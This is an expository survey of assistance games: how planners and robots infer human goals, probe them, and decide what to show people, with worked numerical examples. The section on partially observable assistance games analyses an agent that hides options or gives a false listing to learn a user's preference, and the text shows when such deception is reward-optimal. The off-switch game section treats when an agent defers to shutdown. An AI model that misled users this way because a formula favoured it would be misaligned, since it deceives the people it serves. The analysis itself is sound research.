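Planners such as POMCP account for the value of information and would estimate it correctly with unlimited time. With limited time they tend to underestimate it, according to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024). POMCP spends most of its simulations on actions that have done well so far. Actions that gather information delay the reward and help only if the agent then makes good use of what it learned, so they tend to do badly in early simulations and POMCP rarely tries them later.

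Suppose that in the planner's first simulations, the agent chooses randomly after its first action. If it lays out the ingredients, it then cooks either dish with equal probability, regardless of what the person picks up. This earns 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 on average, while cooking A at once earns 6. The true value of laying out the ingredients is 8.5, but the planner's estimate gets close to that only after enough simulations in which the agent cooks the dish that matches what the person picked up.

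### Learning to work together over many rounds

The methods so far start with a known set of objectives and a model of how the human chooses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well a human and an assistant can do if they have to learn to work together over T rounds. In each round, the human sees that round's θ and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. θ can change from round to round, but its sequence is fixed before play begins.

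They measure success by comparing the pair with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen in hindsight. Their measure, assistance regret, is

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward the players earned)

Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.632, the players aim for only about 63% of the best pair's reward. If the best pair would earn 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,690.

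With 10 objectives and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, fixed pairs of policies to compare. As in Malik and colleagues' method, the planner can leave out the human's policies, because her best reply follows from the assistant's policy. That policy specifies the assistant's response to each action she might take, so she picks the action that, together with its response, best suits her current θ.

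An extra entry never makes one of these menus worse, but it adds less the more the menu already covers. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Suppose she is equally likely to want soup, salad or a sandwich. One entry gives her a good result if she wants soup or salad, and another if she wants salad or a sandwich. On an empty menu, the second entry would satisfy her two times in three. If the first entry is already there, adding the second helps only when she wants a sandwich, one time in three.

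Algorithms can use this property to find a good menu without checking every menu. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the planner mix fractions of entries, which makes the problem easier, and then round the mixture to an actual menu. The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from the rounding.

Their general method has regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. A second method reduces the growth to T^(1/2), which would be 100 in total, or 0.01 per round. It requires the human and the assistant to agree on a code beforehand. When the human wants the assistant to change its policy, she encodes the new one in a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error. No method can improve on the T^(1/2) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

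These rates describe the very long run. With five actions on each side, the first bound has an additional factor of 25, so after 10,000 rounds it is 25,000. The pair can't earn more than 10,000 in that time, so the bound doesn't yet guarantee anything. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say a tighter dependence on the number of actions may be possible. The human also has to follow her own algorithm, repeatedly planning for both players using every θ she has had so far, which few users would do.

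### Why 63% is the limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the best pair's reward in every game, unless RP = NP. That equality would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses games in which the human's actions only send signals and don't affect the reward. Each assistant action satisfies some of the possible preferences. If the human has k signals, the assistant can give at most k different responses, so the pair has to find the k actions that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. The problem is therefore hard even when there is no tradeoff between useful work and informative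 work. But this result concerns the worst case, and an assistant with only a few possible preferences and signals to consider could try every combination.

The guarantee also requires the preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an opponent who chooses each preference θ after studying how the pair has played. With three possible preferences and two signals, this opponent can limit the pair's average reward to one half, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least two thirds. What real users want next may well depend on what the assistant did last time, even though they aren't opponents.

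The most important limitation for queries by action is that the assistant always acts after the human, and nothing it does changes the situation in the next round. It can try a response to find out how much reward that response brings, but it can't lay out ingredients and wait to see which ones the human takes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed θ to future work, along with games in which the assistant also has private information.

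### When each side sees something different

All of these shortcuts rely on θ being the only private information. In a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several players share a reward but each may see a different part of the world. An assistance game in which both players have a partial view is at least as hard as a two-player Dec-POMDP, because the Dec-POMDP is the special case where θ has only one possible value.

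A coordinator can still give each player a rule, but the rule now has to give an action for everything that player might have seen so far. If a player makes one of two observations at each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. With five actions to choose from, there are 5¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for that player, a number with 716 digits. The human's knowledge of θ doesn't cause this growth because she learns it once, at the start.

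Malik and colleagues' update doesn't help here, because it works only if the human knows the true state. If she sees only part of it, the value of her actions depends on her own belief, and the planner would have to track every belief she might have formed from her private observations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, citing a 2000 result by Bernstein and colleagues, report that solving general Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to check, and the general algorithms for Dec-POMDPs take doubly exponential time. The limit of 1 − 1/e depends on the unproven assumption that RP and NP differ, but NEXP-completeness implies, without any such assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP.

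## How do robots prompt people to reveal their goals?

Planning shortcuts such as QMDP save computation, but they give an agent no incentive to find out what the person wants. Roboticists often restore that incentive by manually adding an information bonus to the reward that the planner maximises. The robot then steers people into situations where their next move will reveal a lot about their goals.

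### A bonus for information

The bonus needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

With two possible dishes, entropy is 1 bit at even odds, 0.97 when the agent is 60% sure of one dish, 0.47 at 90% and 0 when it is certain. Information gain is the drop in entropy from the belief b before the person responds to the belief b′ afterwards. The planner can't know her response in advance, so it averages over the responses it predicts:

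score(a) = task reward + w · (H(b) − average H(b′))

The weight w sets how much reward one bit is worth.

In the earlier kitchen example, QMDP scored hidden preparation at 10, laying out both sets of ingredients at 9.5 and asking aloud at 8. These actions yield 0, 0.51 and 0.97 bits of information, respectively. With w = 2, the scores become 10, 10.52 and 9.94, so the agent lays out the ingredients, as it would if it planned fully over its beliefs.

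That result depends on a lucky choice of w. With w below about 0.98, the agent would still choose hidden preparation, and above about 3.3 it would ask. The formula also doesn't adjust w to the stakes. If the right dish were worth 100 instead of 10, the agent ought to ask, but with w = 2 it would still lay out the ingredients. Value of information does adjust to the stakes and counts only information the agent can use, while the bonus rewards any drop in entropy. The bonus is simpler to plan with, though, because the planner only has to predict how its belief will change, not what it would do with every belief it might reach.

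### Testing another driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave such a bonus to a simulated self-driving car. The car had to work out whether the driver of a nearby car was attentive or distracted. It wasn't helping her and she didn't share its reward, so this was a study of probing rather than of assistance. Earlier planners, including Fern and colleagues' kitchen helper, updated their beliefs from whatever the person happened to do. Sadigh and colleagues objected that this gives up the ability to gather information on purpose. Their car maximised

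H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · task reward

Here λ multiplies the task reward instead of the information, so a larger λ means less probing. The researchers set it by experiment.

They first learned a driver's reward function from recorded driving in a simulator. To model a distracted driver, they reduced the function's weight on avoiding collisions. At each step, the planner considered short sequences of movements for its own car and predicted each type of driver's best response, assuming the driver knew the sequence in advance. It looked for movements that would, on average, leave the least entropy in its belief about the driver's type while still earning task reward.

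The planner produced recognisable probes in three scenarios, although nobody had programmed specific ones. On a highway, the car edged into the other driver's lane or braked in front of her. At an intersection, it inched forward. An attentive driver would react, usually by slowing down, while a distracted one would carry on. A comparison car without the information bonus kept to its lane or waited at the intersection, and the two types of driver then behaved much more alike.

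Sadigh and colleagues then tested both cars with eight people aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator. Each person drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. On average, the two cars assigned "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when people were paying attention and 0.34 when they weren't. The probing car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's in both conditions. The probing car also probed less aggressively when doing so became dangerous. With distracted drivers, it returned to its own lane, braked less, and backed out of the intersection.

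Eight young drivers in a simulator are weak evidence about drivers in general. Sadigh and colleagues also claim only that probing gives a better estimate, not that the car then drives better. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) measures how much such estimates could improve driving. It treats freeway lane changes as a POMDP, so knowledge of other drivers has value only if it improves the driving. A planner that knew every driver's hidden state did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were the same. That gap is the most that learning about the drivers could add, so it also limits the benefit of probing them.

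### Critical decision points

A robot that shares a job with a person can often make the person's next move informative about their goal just by choosing which part of the job to do first. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner based on this idea.

Their robot starts with a list of possible goals and a "policy bank" for each one, which is a collection of plausible ways to pursue it. Averaging over the bank for goal g gives π̄_g(a | s, H), the probability that someone with that goal would take action a in state s after the history H. The robot starts with equal odds on every goal and uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. It also uses them to measure how much the goals disagree about what the person will do next:

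M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), summed over every pair of goals i and j

D measures the difference between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

The sandwich-or-soup kitchen has only one pair of goals, so M equals D. Let D be the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the counter is empty, a sandwich-maker is equally likely to take bread or meat, and a soup-maker is equally likely to take any of the three ingredients, so M is 1/3. Once the agent has prepared the meat, the sandwich-maker can only take bread, while the soup-maker is equally likely to take bread or tomatoes, so M rises to 1/2. If the agent then adds one unit of bread, the two have no move in common, so M is 1.

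Unlike information gain, M doesn't depend on the agent's belief. An agent that is already 99% sure of the sandwich still gets M = 1 in that last state, although her move can yield only 0.08 bits on average. Ghose and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a robot that acts on its current uncertainty may over-explore states that are unlikely to reveal the true goal. When history doesn't matter, the robot can also calculate M for every state in advance. However, M gives full weight to disagreements between goals the robot has practically ruled out.

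The planner chooses an action by looking several moves ahead, alternating between the robot's moves and the person's. It predicts the person's moves using the policies for whichever goal seems most likely. It scores each possible future on task progress and informativeness, takes the first step towards the best one, and plans again after the person responds. If it can't reach an informative state, it chooses based on task progress alone.

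### Thirty recipes

Ghose and colleagues tested the planner on 30 recipes for oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothies and stew. The person always moved first, then took turns with the robot. For this task, the planner measured progress by "generality", the number of recipes an action fits. Fetching a spoon fits many recipes, while pouring something into a particular container fits few. As the robot completes the shared steps, the steps left for the person are specific to her dish. In one example, the robot's best guesses are parfait and oatmeal, and it fetches a spoon. The person then fetches sugar, which only the parfait needs, and the robot brings a glass.

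In simulation, the person was a program that followed the recipe without mistakes. The planner searched four moves ahead and considered the five most likely actions at each move, for up to 625 possible sequences. A neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences estimated how likely each recipe was. It identified the right recipe for 84% of the sequences held back for testing.

Ghose and colleagues compared their planner with three others. One adapted Sadigh and colleagues' information-gain method to cooking. Another, Bayesian Delegation, inferred what the person was doing and helped with the most likely recipe, but didn't try to prompt her to reveal her goal. Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues had introduced the third, the original version of critical decision points, in *Planning with Critical Decision Points*. It ignored the history of the interaction.

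A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither side wasted a move, and a robot that did everything wrong could double that number. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed. The simulation figures are averages over all 30 recipes in three trials, and the other columns each cover one recipe made with a physical robot arm.

| Method | Simulation | Kale tomato smoothie, real robot | Nut chocolate parfait, real robot |
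|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the new planner usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the recipe and its last wrong guess around the middle. Both came earlier than with any other method, and the planner guessed correctly at a larger share of the steps. The first correct guess can be luck, so the last wrong guess is the better measure of when the robot had identified the person's goal.

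History mattered because an action's meaning depends on what came before. Without it, the robot fetched a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe on the list uses together.

The tests with the physical robot were demonstrations rather than a user study. One of the researchers played the human, always began with the same action, and described each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. The tests show that the system can run on a real arm, but not how people unfamiliar with the method would respond.

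The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the information term, either. The information-gain planner was also rewarded for steps towards the most likely recipe, while the new planner favoured steps that many recipes share. Some of the gap between 7.02 and 0.70 extra steps may therefore come from committing to a recipe too early. On the real robot, the information-gain planner fetched an onion for the smoothie. Bayesian Delegation was at a further disadvantage because it was designed for cooks who act at the same time, and here it looked only two moves ahead.

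Ghose and colleagues also ran their planner with one term at a time. With only the generality term, the robot predicted the goal well but wasted steps on actions that were too general. With only the information term, it wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly, even though that term is meant to reveal the goal. The printed formula may explain this. In it, the planner minimises a sum that includes the change in the robot's belief, which would favour actions that don't change the belief, although the text describes the opposite. If the program followed the formula, the robot drew out the goal mostly by doing the shared steps first. The full planner did better than either term alone on every measure.

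### Hide-and-seek

The second test was not cooperative. A robot seeker had to catch a hider that followed one of several secret routes, and each could see only what was in front of its camera. The map was small enough for the seeker to calculate beforehand the critical decision points, where the routes split. The seeker then planned its movements to bring the hider close to one of these points while also getting closer to the hider itself.

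The hider ran away whenever it saw the seeker and resumed its route once it felt safe. The seeker learned to show itself briefly, so that the hider fled towards a place where the routes split, and then to move out of view. When the hider set off again, its direction revealed which route it was taking. A seeker that only chased the hider kept triggering the same escape, which revealed little about where the hider was going.

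Ghose and colleagues ran each simulated experiment for 20 episodes of up to 100 steps, with six to eight possible routes for the hider. In all four environments, their seeker caught the hider faster than either a seeker that explored at random or one that only tried to get closer. They then ran five trials for each of six routes with real wheeled robots. Their seeker needed 27 steps on average, compared with about 66 for random exploration and 51 for chasing. A researcher steered the hider along routes from the seeker's list, so this test didn't include independent participants either. They measured time to capture because the seeker saw the hider too rarely for a step-by-step count of correct guesses to mean much.

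### Changing the person's environment

An agent can look for critical decision points, the places in a given environment where a person's actions are revealing. It may also be able to change what those actions lead to. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that chooses a policy at the start of each episode and reveals it to the human, who then chooses her best response. If the learner's job is to unlock doors, its policy determines the layout of a maze, and the human's path through the maze is evidence of where the rewards are.

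Some maze layouts reveal very little about what a person wants. If only one route is open, she takes it whatever her goal is. Watching her again in the same maze can reduce noise, but it can't separate two reward functions that predict the same path. If the learner can't affect the environment at all, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and if the person can't affect it, her actions reveal nothing.

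Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change what the person should do, so her behaviour can't reveal which version is right. This ambiguity always remains, but it is harmless because the best help is the same for every version. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the learner can determine everything else in a single episode if the person responds perfectly, the learner sees her whole policy, and it can give her actions any consequences.

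To see the idea behind the proof, suppose soup is worth 0 to a person and a sandwich is worth 1, and the learner guesses that salad is worth 0.7. In one situation, she has a salad and may swap it for a gamble with a 70% chance of a sandwich and a 30% chance of soup. In another, she has the gamble and may swap it for a salad. If she declines the first swap, salad is worth at least 0.7 to her. If she also declines the second, it is worth at most 0.7, so its value must be exactly 0.7.

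But the learner had to build 0.7 into the offers. If it had guessed 0.6, she would have kept the salad and swapped the gamble, which would show only that the guess was too low. So the theorem shows how to check a guess in one episode, but not how to find the answer that quickly. In this example, the check also relies on her declining a swap when she is indifferent. Kleine Büning and colleagues call their assumption of complete control over the environment very strong.

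Their practical algorithm requires less and has no information bonus. It keeps every reward function that fits her behaviour so far, picks one, and follows the policy that would be best if that one were true. When her response contradicts the chosen function, the algorithm discards it and any others that the response rules out. The average loss per episode goes to zero if she responds optimally and breaks ties at random, and if every guess that would lead to bad help also fails to predict at least one of her best responses. Without that last condition, the algorithm could keep helping badly because her responses might never contradict its guess.

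They tested this with simulated humans on a 7 × 7 maze containing three rewards. The human steered a cart, and the learner could unlock two doors at a time. After a few episodes, the learner lost much less reward than a learner that had observed the human only in the first maze. A Bayesian version did the same with a Boltzmann-rational human with an unknown β. More observations in the first maze helped somewhat, but observations in new mazes helped much more. They found the same pattern in randomly generated environments with 200 states.

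Human mistakes complicate the choice of environment. Suppose a person with β = 1 can take a dish worth 3 or leave the cooking to the agent, which either makes a dish worth 1 or makes nothing. If the agent would make the dish, she leaves the cooking to it 12% of the time, and the pair earns 2.76 on average. If it would make nothing, she leaves the cooking to it only 5% of the time, and they earn 2.86. A policy of refusing to cook therefore earns more on average, even though cooking is better once she has left the job to the agent. Kleine Büning and colleagues use a case like this to show that there may be no policy that is best from every state. Standard dynamic programming requires such a policy, so they had to use approximations instead.

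### What the robot must know in advance

All of these methods start with a known set of possibilities. Sadigh and colleagues' car considers two types of driver, and Ghose and colleagues' robot has 30 recipes and a policy bank for each. Kleine Büning and colleagues' learner has no list of goals, but it is given every state where a reward might be and how every door works. None of the three can discover a goal outside its set.

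The methods also assume that the goal stays fixed. In the kitchen example, if a person's choices are right 90% of the time, each one multiplies the odds of the dish it points to by nine. After three choices that point to dish A, an agent that began at even odds puts the odds of A at 729 to 1. If the person then changes her mind, three choices that point to B only bring the agent back to even odds. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), which studies cooks who switch recipes, describes both critical decision points and information gain as good for fixed goals but not for changing ones. Sadigh and colleagues note that the probe itself may cause the change, since a defensive driver might become aggressive when a car nudges into her lane.

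Most of all, the robot needs a reliable model of how people respond. Ghose and colleagues assume that people make no mistakes, and their cooking task doesn't let anyone wait or repeat an action. The ban on waiting matters a great deal because the robot gets the person to reveal her goal by leaving her only certain steps to take. If she could wait, she might let the robot carry on instead.

Model errors are a particular problem for a planner that looks for probes, because it chooses the actions for which the model's predicted reactions differ most. A probe may look informative only because one of those predictions is wrong. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), another study of simulated driving, suggests that the agent should also learn how the human adapts to it. With several people, the model has to predict how they react to each other as well as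 to the robot, which *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) describes as a significant obstacle to accurate estimates.

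## What changes when the human cannot see everything either?

A person reacts to what she sees, so an agent that controls what she sees also influences what her reaction reveals. The robots in the previous section changed the situation itself. A software assistant can leave the situation alone and change only her view of it, for example by filtering a list or hiding a log. It may also know things she doesn't, in which case it can inform her as well as learn from her.

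### Two partial views

A partially observable assistance game (POAG) adds three parts to an ordinary assistance game:

- Ωᴴ, the observations the human might receive;
- Ωᴿ, the observations the agent might receive;
- O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state of the world and what both players just did.

The players still share one reward, and only the human knows θ, but each player's policy can now depend only on that player's own observations and actions. Because the agent's action aᴿ appears in O, the agent can affect what the human finds out even when it affects nothing else.

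Hiding information from her needn't give her false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues show that if she knows the rules of the game and the agent's policy, she can still work out accurate probabilities for the state of the world, however much the agent hides. If she knows that the agent removes every spoiled jar from the shelf, she can infer from an empty space that a jar may have spoiled. Hiding things makes her less certain but not wrong, so they call it "interference" rather than deception. Their argument also works if she has only a well-calibrated guess about the agent's policy, but few users of a real assistant have even that.

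### What counts as interference

One observation is more informative than another if the first is enough to produce the second, without any other knowledge of the world, but not the reverse. For example, someone who reads 4°C on a fridge thermometer can report it as "cold", but someone told only "cold" can't recover the exact temperature.

An action interferes with observations if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. An agent that skips a progress report because writing it would delay dinner isn't interfering, since the report would have changed more than what the human knows.

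In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so she should do nothing and earn 0. If the agent turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average rises to 0.5. The best agent therefore turns logging on, even though the log also shows her when the installation has failed.

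Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent has no private information, meaning that the human could work out everything it observes from her own observations, then some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions, and she can take what she sees at face value. If the agent does interfere in an optimal pair, each interfering action can be replaced with the more informative one. The reward can't fall, because she can ignore the additional information and act as before.

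### Hiding things to tell her something

This argument fails when the agent knows something that she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with the rest of her software. Only the agent can see which ones are compatible. It can affect her choice only by removing versions from the list before she sees it. She earns 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

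If two of six available versions are compatible, a random pick from the full list works one time in three. If the agent removes the four incompatible versions, any pick works. Each removal counts as interference, because the agent could have left the version on the list without changing anything else. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the agent to interfere. The human needs no special code, because she can treat the short list as complete.

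The agent wouldn't need to filter the list if it could tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in any POAG, if the agent can send the human messages without penalty, and those messages can convey everything it observes, then some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. They think the problem remains in practice, because messages take time to read, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

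The filtered list is much more useful to her than the full one, but it contains less information if she knows only that some versions are missing. If she knows the agent's policy, she can tell that every version on the list is compatible, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. So Emmons and colleagues give another definition for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the agent could have followed a different policy with the same effects on the world and on immediate reward, and she would have learned more, given that she knew which policy it was following. By this definition, removing the incompatible versions isn't interference.

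An agent can also interfere by not taking a physical action that would have no physical effect. If the agent knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the human changes only what she knows, so not trying it can count as interference.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies with no interference at the policy level, whether or not the agent has private information. This extends the classic theorem that information never has negative value to two players with the same reward. But they prove only that such a pair exists, so a real person may not follow her half of it.

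*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes an assistant that plans what the human will see. In its example, a rescue commander needs a medical kit and would have to search a large floor room by room. A robot puts the kit in its wagon, shows her the contents, and leaves the wagon in room E, where it also has to drop off a fire extinguisher. Moving the kit without showing her would not have helped, because she would still have carried out her original search. The robot can also hide details that would complicate her planning. It accepts a plan only if the plan reduces her total effort, including time spent waiting, and she can tell that it does. Because the robot already knows her goal, it uses its control over her view only to inform her.

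### Hiding things to learn what she wants

An agent that doesn't know a person's goal may have a reason to hide things even if it knows nothing that she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two machines, called nodes, on a computing cluster. Some nodes are built around GPUs, which do many calculations at once, and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU node or a CPU node, but only a little about the brand. The agent knows neither preference. It watches her choose a node and later has to choose one for her.

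If one CPU node and one GPU node are available, the human's choice reveals the preference that matters, which is the type of node she wants. But if both are CPU nodes, she picks her favourite brand, and the agent still doesn't know whether she would rather have had a GPU. The agent can prevent this by making one of the CPU nodes look like a GPU node, so that her choice shows which type she prefers.

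In their formal version, getting the right brand is worth 1 and getting the right type for the later job is worth 10. Suppose that the agent starts from even odds on both preferences, and that they are unrelated. When both nodes have CPUs, its options are worth:

| What the agent does | Her choice now | The later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows both nodes as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Makes one look like a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
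| Asks her which type she prefers, at a cost of c | 1 | 10 | 11 − c |

With the false listing, she chooses by type and gets her favourite brand only half the time, so she loses 0.5. In return, the agent gets the later job right every time instead of half the time.

An honest question is better than the false listing if asking it reduces the payoff by less than 0.5. If it reduces the payoff by between 0.5 and 5, the false listing is best, followed by the question and then by showing the nodes as they are. The false listing is also only worthwhile if the agent is sufficiently unsure which type she wants. If the agent is already 95% certain, showing the nodes as they are is worth 1 + 9.5 = 10.5, and it gains nothing by hiding anything.

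Emmons and colleagues defend the example by pointing out that an assistant may have to make many decisions for her, and asking about each one would be a burden. Repetition makes it more important to learn her preference, but it doesn't necessarily favour the false listing. If the same preference governs a hundred later jobs, one question settles them all, and asking is still better whenever the burden of asking is less than 0.5. The argument for hiding is strongest when each decision depends on a different preference, because she would then have to answer a new question every time.

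The human needn't choose differently even if she knows that the agent sometimes gives false listings. Suppose a listing shows one GPU node and one CPU node. If it is genuine, she benefits from picking the type she prefers. If it is false, both nodes are equally likely to be her favourite brand, so she loses nothing by choosing as though it were genuine. This assumes that the listing doesn't show the brands, and it considers only her reward from the two jobs, not whether the agent should mislead her at all.

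The false listing, unlike the filtered software list, is interference by both definitions. She learns nothing in return for what it hides, even if she knows the agent's policy.

### What an ideal human would do, and why talking helps

The theorem on whole policies implies that there is an equally good solution in which the agent hides nothing. In this example, that solution requires the human to ignore the brands when she faces two CPU nodes. She picks node 1 if she generally wants GPUs and node 2 if she generally wants CPUs. The agent learns her preference, and she gets her favourite brand half the time, so the pair earn 10.5, the same as with the false listing.

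This only works if both of them know the code. If she picks by brand while the agent reads her choice as a code, its later decision is no better than a guess and the total is 6. If she uses the code but the agent reads it backwards, the agent always gets the later job wrong and the total is 0.5. The learning methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how a pair could learn a shared code over many rounds, but someone choosing a node for the first time hasn't had those rounds. Signaling also loses her half a point on average because she cares about the brand, whereas in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* the human signals through actions that are equally good for the task.

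Emmons and colleagues consider it more plausible that she "acts naively", meaning that whenever her choice can't affect how the world develops, she picks whatever gives her the most immediate reward. They prove that in some POAGs, including this one, in every optimal pair either the human doesn't act naively or the agent interferes by both definitions. This remains true if the agent has no private information, and even if it can send her any message.

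Messages from the agent don't help if the human can reply only by picking a node and always picks her favourite brand. The agent could ask her which type she prefers, or even propose the code, but it won't get an answer.

She needs a way to reply that doesn't use up her choice. If she can say "GPU" and then pick the node she likes better, the pair earn the full 11. Emmons and colleagues prove that with unlimited, effortless communication in both directions, every POAG has an optimal pair in which the human acts naively, assuming that the agent is honest, and the agent doesn't interfere by either definition. Her messages remove the need to test her preferences, and the agent's messages remove the need to filter what she sees. In the example, however, communication effort worth just 0.5 is enough to cancel the advantage.

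### Leaving out details to make a choice easier

Interference can help even when neither player has private information, if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The agent can show her the full manual, which identifies the better setting and how much better it is, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting. With the summary, she knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average.

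A perfectly rational human would choose correctly either way. The Boltzmann model says that people are careless when little is at stake, so the two pages lead to different mistakes. At β = 1:

| What she reads | Picks correctly when it is worth 1 | Picks correctly when it is worth 7 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73% | 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary makes her more careful when the stakes are low and slightly less careful when they are high. Overall she gains about 0.07.

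Emmons and colleagues prove that for any positive β, there is a game without private information in which every optimal agent interferes, by both definitions, with a human who chooses this way. But less reliable people don't always need less information. In this example, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77, because someone who chooses almost at random needs the large difference of 7 to influence her choice. At very high β, the summary is still better, but only slightly, because she rarely makes mistakes with either.

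The incentive comes entirely from the formula. Emmons and colleagues motivate it by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation does not depend on length. If real people were as careful about small stakes as about large ones, the summary would have no advantage. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

### How much should the agent hide?

When the agent hides options from the human, it can remove information she could have used. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the agent sees the second attribute of some or all of them. The agent can't tell her what it sees, but it can hide products. She then chooses among the remaining products according to the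 Boltzmann formula, using only the first attribute. If the agent has to hide a fixed number of products, it should hide those with the lowest second attribute, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

If she always picks the product that looks best to her, probability theory gives the average value of her choice:

| Products hidden | Agent sees no attributes | Agent sees two | Agent sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
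| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the agent knows nothing that the human doesn't, it should hide no products. If it sees two attributes, it should hide one product, and if it sees all five, it should hide two or three. Hiding four leaves the human no choice, so her knowledge can't affect which product is chosen.

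Hiding products can still be best if the human's choices are nearly random. With nothing hidden, a random choice is worth 1.00, while an agent that sees two attributes can raise this to 1.21 by hiding all but one product. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, with 30,000 trials for each setting and β ranging from 0.01 to 100. Hiding helped more when the agent knew more and the human was less reliable.

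The human in this simulation is a formula, and the agent never has to learn what she wants. The experiment therefore tests whether filtering can pass on information, but not whether it can query her preferences, which the paper lists as future work.

### Waiting for approval

An agent can also query a person by announcing its plan and waiting to see whether she stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision. The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

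Let p(U) be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the agent can either clear the kitchen counter now or wait for the human to decide. There is an 80% chance that clearing it is worth 4, and a 20% chance that it would ruin something she needs and be worth −10. Acting at once is worth 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 on average. If the agent waits and she always decides correctly, the outcome is worth 4 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which averages 3.2. Waiting is therefore worth Δ = 3.2 − 1.2 = 2 more than acting at once.

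This is the value of information, because the agent learns from her decision whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she is rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. The agent therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly confident about U. The result depends on her choice being connected to U. The agent would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to random power failures, such as those caused by lightning.

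Waiting is worth less if the person can make mistakes. In the counter-clearing example, if she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 3.2 − 5.2e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below about 38%. If the agent is 99% sure that clearing the counter is fine, the limit falls to about 2.5%. An agent that is completely sure of U should wait only for someone who never makes mistakes.

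If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[p′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

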